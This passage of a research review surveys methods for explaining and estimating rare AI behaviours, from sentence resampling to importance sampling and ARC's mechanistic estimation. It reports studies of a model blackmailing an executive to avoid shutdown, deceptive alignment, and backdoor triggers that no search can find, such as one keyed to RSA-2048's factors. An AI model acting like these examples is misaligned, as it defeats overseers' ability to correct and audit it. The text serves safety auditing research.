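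Researchers have mostly used resampling to study chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled at individual tokens to find places where the distribution of final answers changes abruptly. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method that starts from the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and tries only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. These choices suit ordinary answers but would rule out most paths to a rare behaviour, because a single token that raises the prefix value a thousandfold has a probability of at most 0.1%.

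Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence, writing a new one in its place, and 100 times from just after it. They compared the final answers, leaving out any continuation in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one. A solution had 144 sentences on average, so testing every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations.

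Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did calculations. In one solution, the model was heading for the wrong answer until its 13th sentence proposed another way to do the conversion, after which most continuations were correct. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not show this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation it led to.

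*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, applied the method to a harmful behaviour, blackmail. In the scenario, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models, and resampled every sentence 100 times.

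Deleting a sentence often had little effect because the model wrote the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text, then compared the outcomes with those of the original. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where 0 means no change. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues do not treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a motive could affect the model's computations without appearing in its text.

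They also found that handwritten replacement sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on how often it happened, while sentences with the same purpose that the model had produced at that point sometimes eliminated it. Testing a rare behaviour with handwritten text could therefore make its causes look weaker than they are.

Some responses develop gradually, with no single turning point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They took chains of thought that had followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied their opening sentences into responses to the same questions without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the rise was usually gradual. A rare behaviour could build up in the same way. Twenty sentences that each double the prefix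 value multiply it by about a million, even if none of them is unusual for the model to write.

These experiments explain how particular responses unfolded. Another study by Macar and colleagues pools many responses, so it comes closer to explaining a tendency. They had an 8-billion-parameter model decide whether to interview a job candidate, using eight résumés on which its answers varied. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of thought, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They then calculated how much each group changed the chance of an interview.

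Remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly pushed the model towards rejection. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a rejection but had hardly any effect, because earlier sentences had already determined the decision. The model was also somewhat more likely to write the damaging kinds of sentence about one group of candidates than another, which matches the bias in its decisions. Pooling works here because the model answered yes about 46% of the time. If the outcome were one in a million, nearly all the single resamples would show no change.

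### Noise and cut-off points

Many apparent turning points are sampling noise. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens to study two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. When they sampled hundreds of endings at each point, most of the jumps they had seen in smaller samples disappeared, leaving long flat stretches and a few abrupt changes. When they started with 30 endings per point, averaging over neighbouring points within each flat stretch gave about the same accuracy as sampling 3.3 times as many endings. Averaging did not help at the largest jumps, and it would do little for the early part of a rare response, where the neighbouring estimates are all zero too.

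A limit on the length of the new endings can also create false turning points. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut the reasoning of two small models at various points and allowed each new ending about 1,000 tokens of further reasoning. Success often rose sharply at some point, which looked like a breakthrough. Bulut then had the models start over with the same total number of tokens. Of 178 combinations of model and problem, only one met his standard for a point where the existing text gave a large advantage over a fresh start. In most of the others that had seemed to show a breakthrough, the remaining work had become short enough to fit the limit. An auditor who cuts off long replies could similarly mistake the point where a harmful answer has room to finish for the point where the model becomes likely to give it.

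An approach that takes less compute is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the outcome from the model's activations. However, Bulut found that information about the question alone predicted success with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised the score to only 0.85, an increase within the margin of error. A probe can therefore seem to detect a turn in the response when it has only detected that the question is difficult.

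### Scoring a response that already exists

Some methods avoid resampling by scoring the response the auditor already has. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called AttriCoT. It deletes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and measures the change in the log-probability of every later sentence. It then fits a linear model to these changes to score each pair of sentences. AttriCoT generates no new text and takes about one model run per sentence, or roughly 150 runs for a 144-sentence chain of thought.

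Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five sets of questions. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of later sentences fell. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the best version of a related method from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks the model's attention to a sentence. The test may favour AttriCoT because it measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to rank sentences.

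This kind of scoring works even for very unlikely responses, but it explains only the text being scored. The identity for finite changes can extend it to a whole behaviour, at least for sentences in the prompt. An auditor could delete a sentence, measure how the probability of each of many typical harmful responses changes, and average the ratios to get the change in the whole behaviour's probability. AttriCoT's scores would need adjusting first, because it averages log-probabilities over the tokens in each sentence instead of adding them.

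Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to carry out tasks, raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal an agent's history one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. In one of their eight constructed cases, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was a message in which the user reported ignoring the assistant's earlier advice, buying an expensive laptop and making money from it. The gains add up in the same way as the logarithms of the prefix-value ratios, but they measure the probability of one exact wording, so an equally bad recommendation worded differently would not count.

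*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a much larger set of 1,351 agent histories. A language model, with human review, had labelled the main cause of an action or refusal in each history. The paper compared the step-by-step method with leave-one-out scoring, which removes one step from the full history and measures the fall in log-probability. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

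| Behaviour and position of its cause | Step by step | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action, cause immediately before | 100% | 100% |
| Intended action, cause further back | 47% | 12% |
| Unsafe action, cause immediately before | 41% | 85% |
| Unsafe action, cause further back | 30% | 37% |
| Refusal, cause immediately before | 18% | 95% |
| Refusal, cause further back | 13% | 45% |

The perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence, because those histories usually contained only two possible causes. Overall, leave-one-out scoring was right 54% of the time and the step-by-step method 37%. Both did worse when other steps separated the cause from the behaviour. Leave-one-out scoring probably misses many distant causes because the agent has already acted on them, so its later steps keep the final action likely even when the cause is removed. Some histories could also have more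 than one reasonable label, so an answer that differs from the given label is not necessarily wrong.

### From responses to internal causes

A sequence of sentences or actions shows how a behaviour came about, but not what in the model made it possible. Some researchers investigate this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features that people can often interpret. OpenAI used one to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that it calls a "misaligned persona". It first listed the features whose activations changed most after the harmful training, so the evidence concerns a change in the model's general tendency, not one response.

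Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use attribution to trace misaligned responses to sparse-autoencoder features. A feature helps to explain the behaviour if it gets credit for many typical misaligned responses, since a feature that gets credit for only one may explain just that response's wording.

Researchers can also try to explain a judge's verdict on the response, so that the exact wording doesn't matter. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe a method that learns to rank a model's components, or the changes that training made to its weights, by their importance for a chosen outcome. They used it to find which of these changes make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse requests. A judge scored the model's responses for refusal, and reinforcement learning used the scores to improve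 the ranking. Restoring the top 1% of the weights to their values before that training removed the refusals, while the model kept its other abilities. This explains the behaviour as a whole, but 1% of the model is about 80 million weights, too many for a person to interpret one by one.

The method suits refusals because they are common. If the target were a one-in-a-million harmful answer, the judge would give almost every response the same score, leaving too little variation for a useful ranking. When a harmful answer is rare because the model nearly always refuses, explaining the refusals may be the easier way to find out what keeps it rare.

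## How can the rate be estimated when the trigger is a rare input?

Model A from the first section misbehaves only on the one query in a million that contains its trigger, so measuring its rate by direct sampling would take many millions of prompts. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, looked for ways to estimate such rates with far fewer. They define the behaviour as outputting a single target token and run the models at temperature 0, so the rate is the probability that the target has the largest logit in the vocabulary on a random prompt.

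The probability that a random prompt triggers the behaviour depends on how the prompts are drawn. Wu and Hilton built prompts of about 20 to 35 tokens by drawing the token at each position independently from a fixed distribution. One of their eight prompt distributions produces strings of Spanish words, another produces hexadecimal digits, and another begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capital letters. The prompts are mostly gibberish, but the exact probability of each one is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes importance sampling much easier.

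### Searching for triggers

Importance sampling draws prompts from a proposal, an altered distribution in which the target is more common, and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model outputs the target exactly when a certain word appears in both of two positions, and a random prompt has the word in each position independently with a probability of one in 1,000. The rate is then one in a million. If an auditor instead puts the word in each position half the time, a quarter of the prompts will produce the target. The combination is 250,000 times more common than in the original distribution, so each occurrence is given a weight of 1/250,000. Multiplying a quarter by this weight gives the correct rate of one in a million.

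In practice the auditor doesn't know the trigger, so the difficulty lies in finding a good proposal. Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), builds one from gradients:

1. Draw 256 prompts. For every position and every token in the vocabulary, use the gradient to estimate how much putting that token there would raise the target's logit.
2. Average these scores over the prompts and over earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight.
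3. Multiply each token's original probability by e^(score/T), where T controls how strongly the scores count, and rescale the results to sum to 1.
4. Draw the next 256 prompts from this new distribution. Give each prompt that produces the target a weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one, and give the others zero.
5. Repeat for 256 rounds and average all the weights.

ITGIS chooses each token separately, so it can miss combinations. If a model outputs the target only when the last two tokens are identical, no token looks helpful by itself. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores whole prompts. Its proposal gives each prompt a probability proportional to the prompt's original probability times e^(target's logit/T).

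There are too many prompts to sample from that distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through them. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that ensures the walk visits each prompt, in the long run, at the frequency set by the proposal distribution. MHIS runs 32 walks at once, discards the first third of each, and reweights the remaining prompts. Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestion step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They point out that an auditor can turn any method of searching for failures into an estimator this way if they can calculate the weights.

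### Extrapolating from ordinary prompts

A search that never finds a trigger gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's other two methods do not need to find one. They fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits on ordinary random prompts, then calculate how often the target token would have the highest logit under that distribution.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler of the two. It measures the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit on each prompt, and assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. If the gap averages −20 with a standard deviation of 4, the target wins when the gap is five standard deviations above its average, which happens about three times in ten million. Small errors matter a great deal this far out, since a standard deviation of 4.5 would make the answer 15 times larger. (The version they tested uses a slightly different formula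 with fitted constants.)

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the last internal vector, a list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates all its logits:

1. Record this vector for 65,536 ordinary prompts. Rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
2. Find the shortest vector, measured from the average, that would make the target win.
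3. Split each recorded vector into the part that lies along this direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every such part with every remainder, including those from different prompts. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the fraction that make the target win, which a sorting trick finds without checking every pair.

Suppose the target wins only if the part along the chosen direction and the remainder are both unusual, and each is unusual on one prompt in 10,000. If the two are independent, the rate is 10⁻⁸. The 65,536 prompts would contain about 6.6 unusual cases of each kind, but almost certainly no prompt where both are unusual. Recombining every part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion vectors, of which about 43 win, and that matches the true rate. But the rescaling only removes correlation, and two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If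 the unusual cases tended to occur on the same prompts, QLD's estimate would be too low.

### Accuracy on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and limited each method to roughly 2¹⁶ model runs (65,536). With that many runs, direct sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

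They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. Underestimates are penalised more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first replaced each method's estimate x with ax^c + b, fitting the constants using the true probabilities of other tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

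| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents direct sampling. The search methods did best but were still not very accurate. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high.

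ITGIS became less accurate as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Results also differed greatly between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS 2.30 for prompts that paired letters with words ("A for American"). For Spanish words, ITGIS had the lowest loss of the three methods at 1.66, followed by QLD at 1.77 and MHIS at 2.19. Giving QLD many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, so its main fault was the assumption of independence.

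This set-up differs greatly from an audit, because real prompts do not consist of independent tokens and a company worried about one token could block it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a judge to extend the framework to more realistic behaviours. For example, the target could be a second model outputting "yes" when asked whether the first model's code contains a bug.

### A different scoring rule

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring. Fitting it requires the true probabilities of similar tokens, which an auditor would not have. The search methods also often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the adjustment hides this serious fault by replacing those zeros with a reasonable constant.

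Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, stays finite when the estimate is zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = q.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. For other values of α, Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by p^(α−2), so that equal relative errors receive about the same penalty at every level of rarity. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high receives almost exactly the same penalty as one ten times too low.

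| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | New loss with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 16 |
| Zero, when the truth is 10⁻⁷ | infinite | about 330 |

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It reaches the rare event in stages, moving through the model's activations instead of through prompts:

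1. Record the final activations on ordinary prompts, rescale them, and fit a distribution to each coordinate. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve, so it allows for more extreme values.
2. Score each activation by the target's logit minus the largest other logit. The target wins when the score reaches zero.
3. Take a population of activations, set a threshold that some of them pass, discard the rest, and copy the survivors.
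4. Move the copies about at random in a way that follows the fitted distribution, and reject any move that takes a score below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each stage.

For example, if a tenth of the population survived each of seven stages, the estimate would be 10⁻⁷, although no stage involved an event rarer than one in ten.

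With α at 1.5, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps its score under a loss that mainly penalizes underestimates. An auditor concerned about a catastrophe might also prefer overestimates, but an estimate that is too high by an unknown factor is of little use for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

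GA-AMLS's estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. It too assumes that the coordinates are independent, because it fits each one separately. It can also reach activations that no actual prompt would produce. Some of the measured error on the rarest tokens may come from the reference values rather than the methods, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would have appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion prompts used to calculate those values.

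### Estimating from prompts and responses alone

Most auditors outside an AI company can't see a model's logits or gradients. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduced RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and responses. It applies to whole responses instead of single tokens.

RARETRAP starts by drawing 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space where a small open model, the surrogate, represents tokens. Replacing each point with the nearest token gives a 40-token prompt. This defines a random prompt exactly and lets the method alter prompts by making small changes to the 200 numbers.

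The researchers measured how often models wrote responses of at least 20,000 tokens, or repeated themselves almost endlessly. Both behaviours waste computing time. One test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went as follows:

1. Of 1,000 random prompts, the tenth with the longest responses produced at least 878 tokens.
2. Altering those 100 prompts, and rejecting any change that took the response below 878 tokens, gave a new population of 1,000. The top tenth of these reached 1,719 tokens.
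3. The same procedure gave a third population, whose top tenth reached 8,118 tokens.
4. In the fourth population, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. Producing it took 3,700 responses, and the same number of responses to random prompts would have contained only about one of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an estimated rate of 1.3%. These two models sampled their responses at random, so their rates depend on chance in the response as well as on the choice of prompt.

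Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models, this time always taking the most likely token. With the same surrogate, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the surrogate changed the prompts, which sometimes changed the estimate greatly. The rate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 was 55% when it served as its own surrogate and 0.9% when a small Qwen model did. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as predictions of how often users would see the behaviour.

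RARETRAP agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared them. Its lowest estimates were around one in 10,000, far above the probabilities in Wu and Hilton's tests, and Eshra and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. RARETRAP also depends on the behaviour coming in degrees. Response length does, since a 2,000-token response is a step towards a 20,000-token one, but a model with a secret trigger phrase may behave normally until the whole phrase is present.

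### Triggers that no search can find

Wu and Hilton use a thought experiment to argue that searching will sometimes fail. SHA-256 is a function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a chosen hash. If a model's output were the hash of its prompt, importance sampling would find no prompts that produce a particular output and would estimate its probability as zero. But anyone who recognised the function could treat its output as random and calculate the probability as one in 2²⁵⁶ without searching.

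That rate is too small to matter, but the same problem can arise at rates high enough to matter. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the first 40 bits of its prompt's hash are zeros, which is true of about one prompt in a trillion. A prompt whose hash starts with 39 zeros is no closer to being a trigger than any other prompt, so neither gradients nor splitting would help, and a search would take about a trillion attempts. Someone who understood the model's workings could calculate the rate without finding a trigger.

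QLD and GA-AMLS would probably fail on this model too. Both methods use ordinary prompts to estimate how activations vary, so if none of those prompts activates the mechanism, the samples may contain no sign of it.

Wu and Hilton are particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it seems to be in training or testing. They suggest estimating the rate of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive after release. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model could not cause one by accident on a strange prompt.

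Even a perfect estimate of the rate can be falsely reassuring. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes an example he credits to Paul Christiano. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but its testers could not produce them. A random guess of the right length would have roughly a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of the factors. The rate would therefore be so low that training the model to reduce it would have no noticeable effect, yet anyone could trigger the behaviour once somebody published the factors.

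According to Matolcsi, the Center accepts this objection and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but he knows of no proposed solution. To discover such a trigger, an auditor would need to know what the model would do if its input contained the factors, rather than how often that will happen.

### Calculating a rate from the weights

The Alignment Research Center prefers extrapolation to search, although search did better in Wu and Hilton's tests. The Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives two reasons: extrapolation might work when finding a trigger is impossibly hard, and it might offer a new way to make models safer. Training a model to lower an estimate based on its internal workings could reduce failures that nobody has found, whereas using a search-based estimate amounts to finding failures and training against them, which developers already do.

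The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how understanding a model could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

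The Center's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of neural network, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. In the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, the method's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the error that sampling would have. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights, and people need not be able to understand it. The method's error is averaged over randomly chosen questions about the network, to rule out an explanation that merely states the answer.

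"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but the main idea is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose a function takes a 100-bit input, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. Without an explanation of why the output was always 1, a mechanistic method would put it at 100/2¹⁰⁰, because the tests change the estimate for only those 100 inputs. QLD and GA-AMLS do not seem to meet this standard, because they model the activations from samples.

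Sampling usually returns zero for rare events, so a method that only matched sampling would not help with them. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a method able to match sampling on every network would far outperform sampling on trained networks, because these have a lot of structure to exploit.

The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (simple networks without attention) with random weights. Its method tracks the cumulants of the activations, which are summary statistics that include the means, variances and covariances, along with higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, calculates how each layer changes them, and obtains the mean of the output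 without running any inputs through the network.

For a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the method provably reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLUs. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. Their squared error was about 1,000 times smaller with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

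The method also worked for fairly rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a value in the final layer would exceed 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples. For probabilities of around two in a million, the typical error was under 30%, while that many direct samples would nearly always have given an estimate of zero. The method beat the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

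A random network has learned nothing, though, so it has no hidden triggers. The Alignment Research Center has set up a contest to improve these estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, which is running the contest with the Center, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Whether it could work on a trained model

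Matolcsi doubts that good estimates of this kind are possible for real models. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". It could reach that ending in a vast number of ways, each unlikely. If it could also search the web, the answer would depend on what it found there. Long responses are less of an obstacle to sampling methods, which can build up a rare response in stages, so this objection applies mainly to calculating the rate from the weights.

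He also argues that some of the information needed to estimate the rate isn't in the model. Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in about 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, they coincide in 2 prompts in 10,000, or 25 million times as often. The true rate depends on what people write, which the model's weights may not reflect.

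According to Matolcsi, the Center's usual reply is that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows". For example, if a model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, a full explanation of its weights should include this, but otherwise the estimate can leave it out. Matolcsi finds this position reasonable, but he expects that in most cases a model doesn't know how often odd prompts will make it misbehave, so the standard would not help to predict ordinary failures. After a year at the Center, he still could not explain what it means in general for a model to know a probability. The meaning is clearer for a model that is deliberately waiting for a signal, since its planning involves some estimate of how likely the signal is. But he thinks extracting that estimate is much the same as the older problem of finding out what a model believes when it is concealing it, and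 he does not see how calculations over a whole distribution of inputs would help.

He is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, where the aim is to push the number down and its exact value matters less. Even then, the model might learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommended Matolcsi's criticisms to the Center's readers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written later by one of the Center's researchers, partly answers them by proposing to treat the data and the model differently. Training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers or even to fool them, but nothing has shaped people's prompts in that way. An auditor can therefore learn about the prompts by sampling them and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model.

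This would account for correlations common enough to measure. But three rare properties might not occur together in any available sample of prompts, and the estimate would then still depend on an assumption about how they are related.

The same researcher also explains why the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism equally well, no practical analysis of the finished network would find it. The Center plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In one version of the matching sampling principle, producing this explanation takes about as much computing time as training, which would roughly double the computing time needed to build a model.

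The plan for finding structure is at an early stage. The researcher says the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of it, has spent very little time on realistic data, and would regard continued failure on simple examples as a "huge red flag".

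## How can the rate be estimated when the rare thing is the model's own sampled response?

A safety-trained model that refuses a harmful question once may still answer it if someone asks often enough. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models, without any jailbreak. They collected one answer to each question at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1.

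| Model | Questions with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per question.

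The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that a typical question carried a risk of roughly one in 10,000 or more, unless the judge was wrongly marking a similar fraction of safe answers as harmful. The experiment sampled more than three million answers per model but would still usually miss a risk of one in a million.

### Weighting responses from an altered model

Importance sampling saves samples here as it did for rare prompts, but the proposal is now an altered model that misbehaves more often. For a fixed prompt, let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities of a response y under the original model and the proposal, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge marks y as harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful response under the original model is

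P = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the proposal, so an auditor can estimate it by drawing N responses from the proposal, giving each harmful one the weight p(y)/q(y) and each harmless one zero, and averaging the weights. The expected value of this estimate is exactly P, provided that the proposal gives nonzero probability to every harmful response the original model could produce.

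How far a single estimate is likely to be from P depends on the proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1−r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the chance that the proposal produces the behaviour, so the first term is large when the proposal rarely produces it. The second term depends on χ², which measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful responses differs from the original model's. Each harmful response makes up some share of all harmful responses under the original model, and some share under the proposal. χ² is the average of (original share / proposal share − 1)² over the proposal's harmful responses, and it is zero when the shares match.

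Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, and it presents 90% of these answers as fiction and states the other 10% bluntly. The table compares sampling from the original model with three invented proposals, assuming that all answers of the same kind have the same weight.

| Source of samples | Chance of a fictional answer | Chance of a blunt answer | χ² | Samples for 10% error |
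|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0000009 | 0.0000001 | 0 | 100 million |
| Matched proposal | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 100 |
| Lopsided proposal | 0.05 | 0.45 | 7.1 | 1,500 |
| Nearly blind proposal | 0.000005 | 0.5 | 81,000 | 16 million |

All three proposals misbehave half the time, but the nearly blind one needs 160,000 times as many samples as the matched one. The ideal proposal would always misbehave and would match the original model's shares exactly. Every response would then have weight P, so a single sample would give the answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because calculating its probabilities requires knowing P.

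Matching the shares becomes harder as responses get longer, because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token response 5% less likely than the original does, the response's weight is about 28,500.

### How a missed kind of response hides itself

An auditor who takes 1,000 samples from the nearly blind proposal will probably see about 500 blunt answers and no fictional ones. Each blunt answer has a weight of 0.0000002, so the estimate is about one in 10 million, a tenth of the true rate. Repeating the audit would usually give the same estimate to within about 3%.

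About one audit in 200 would include a fictional answer. Its weight of 0.18 would raise the estimate to 0.00018, which is 180 times the true value. The method is correct on average because these occasional overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but an auditor who runs it once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

The standard checks don't detect this problem. One is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls when a few samples dominate the estimate, but 500 blunt answers with equal weights give the maximum of 500. Another check is whether the weights of all the samples, including harmless ones, average close to 1. The missing fictional answers account for only 0.0000009 of that average, so their absence would not be noticeable.

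Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple artificial distribution. When the proposal put too little probability on one side of the rare region, most batches of samples severely underestimated χ², because the responses that contribute most to it are those the proposal rarely produces. They add that a proposal trained on its own samples may concentrate on the first kinds of misbehaviour that appear, making other kinds even less likely to be sampled.

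### Steering the model towards the behaviour

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activations in a chosen direction as it generates text. They find the direction by comparing activations on contrasting sets of examples. Stronger steering makes harmful responses more common, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

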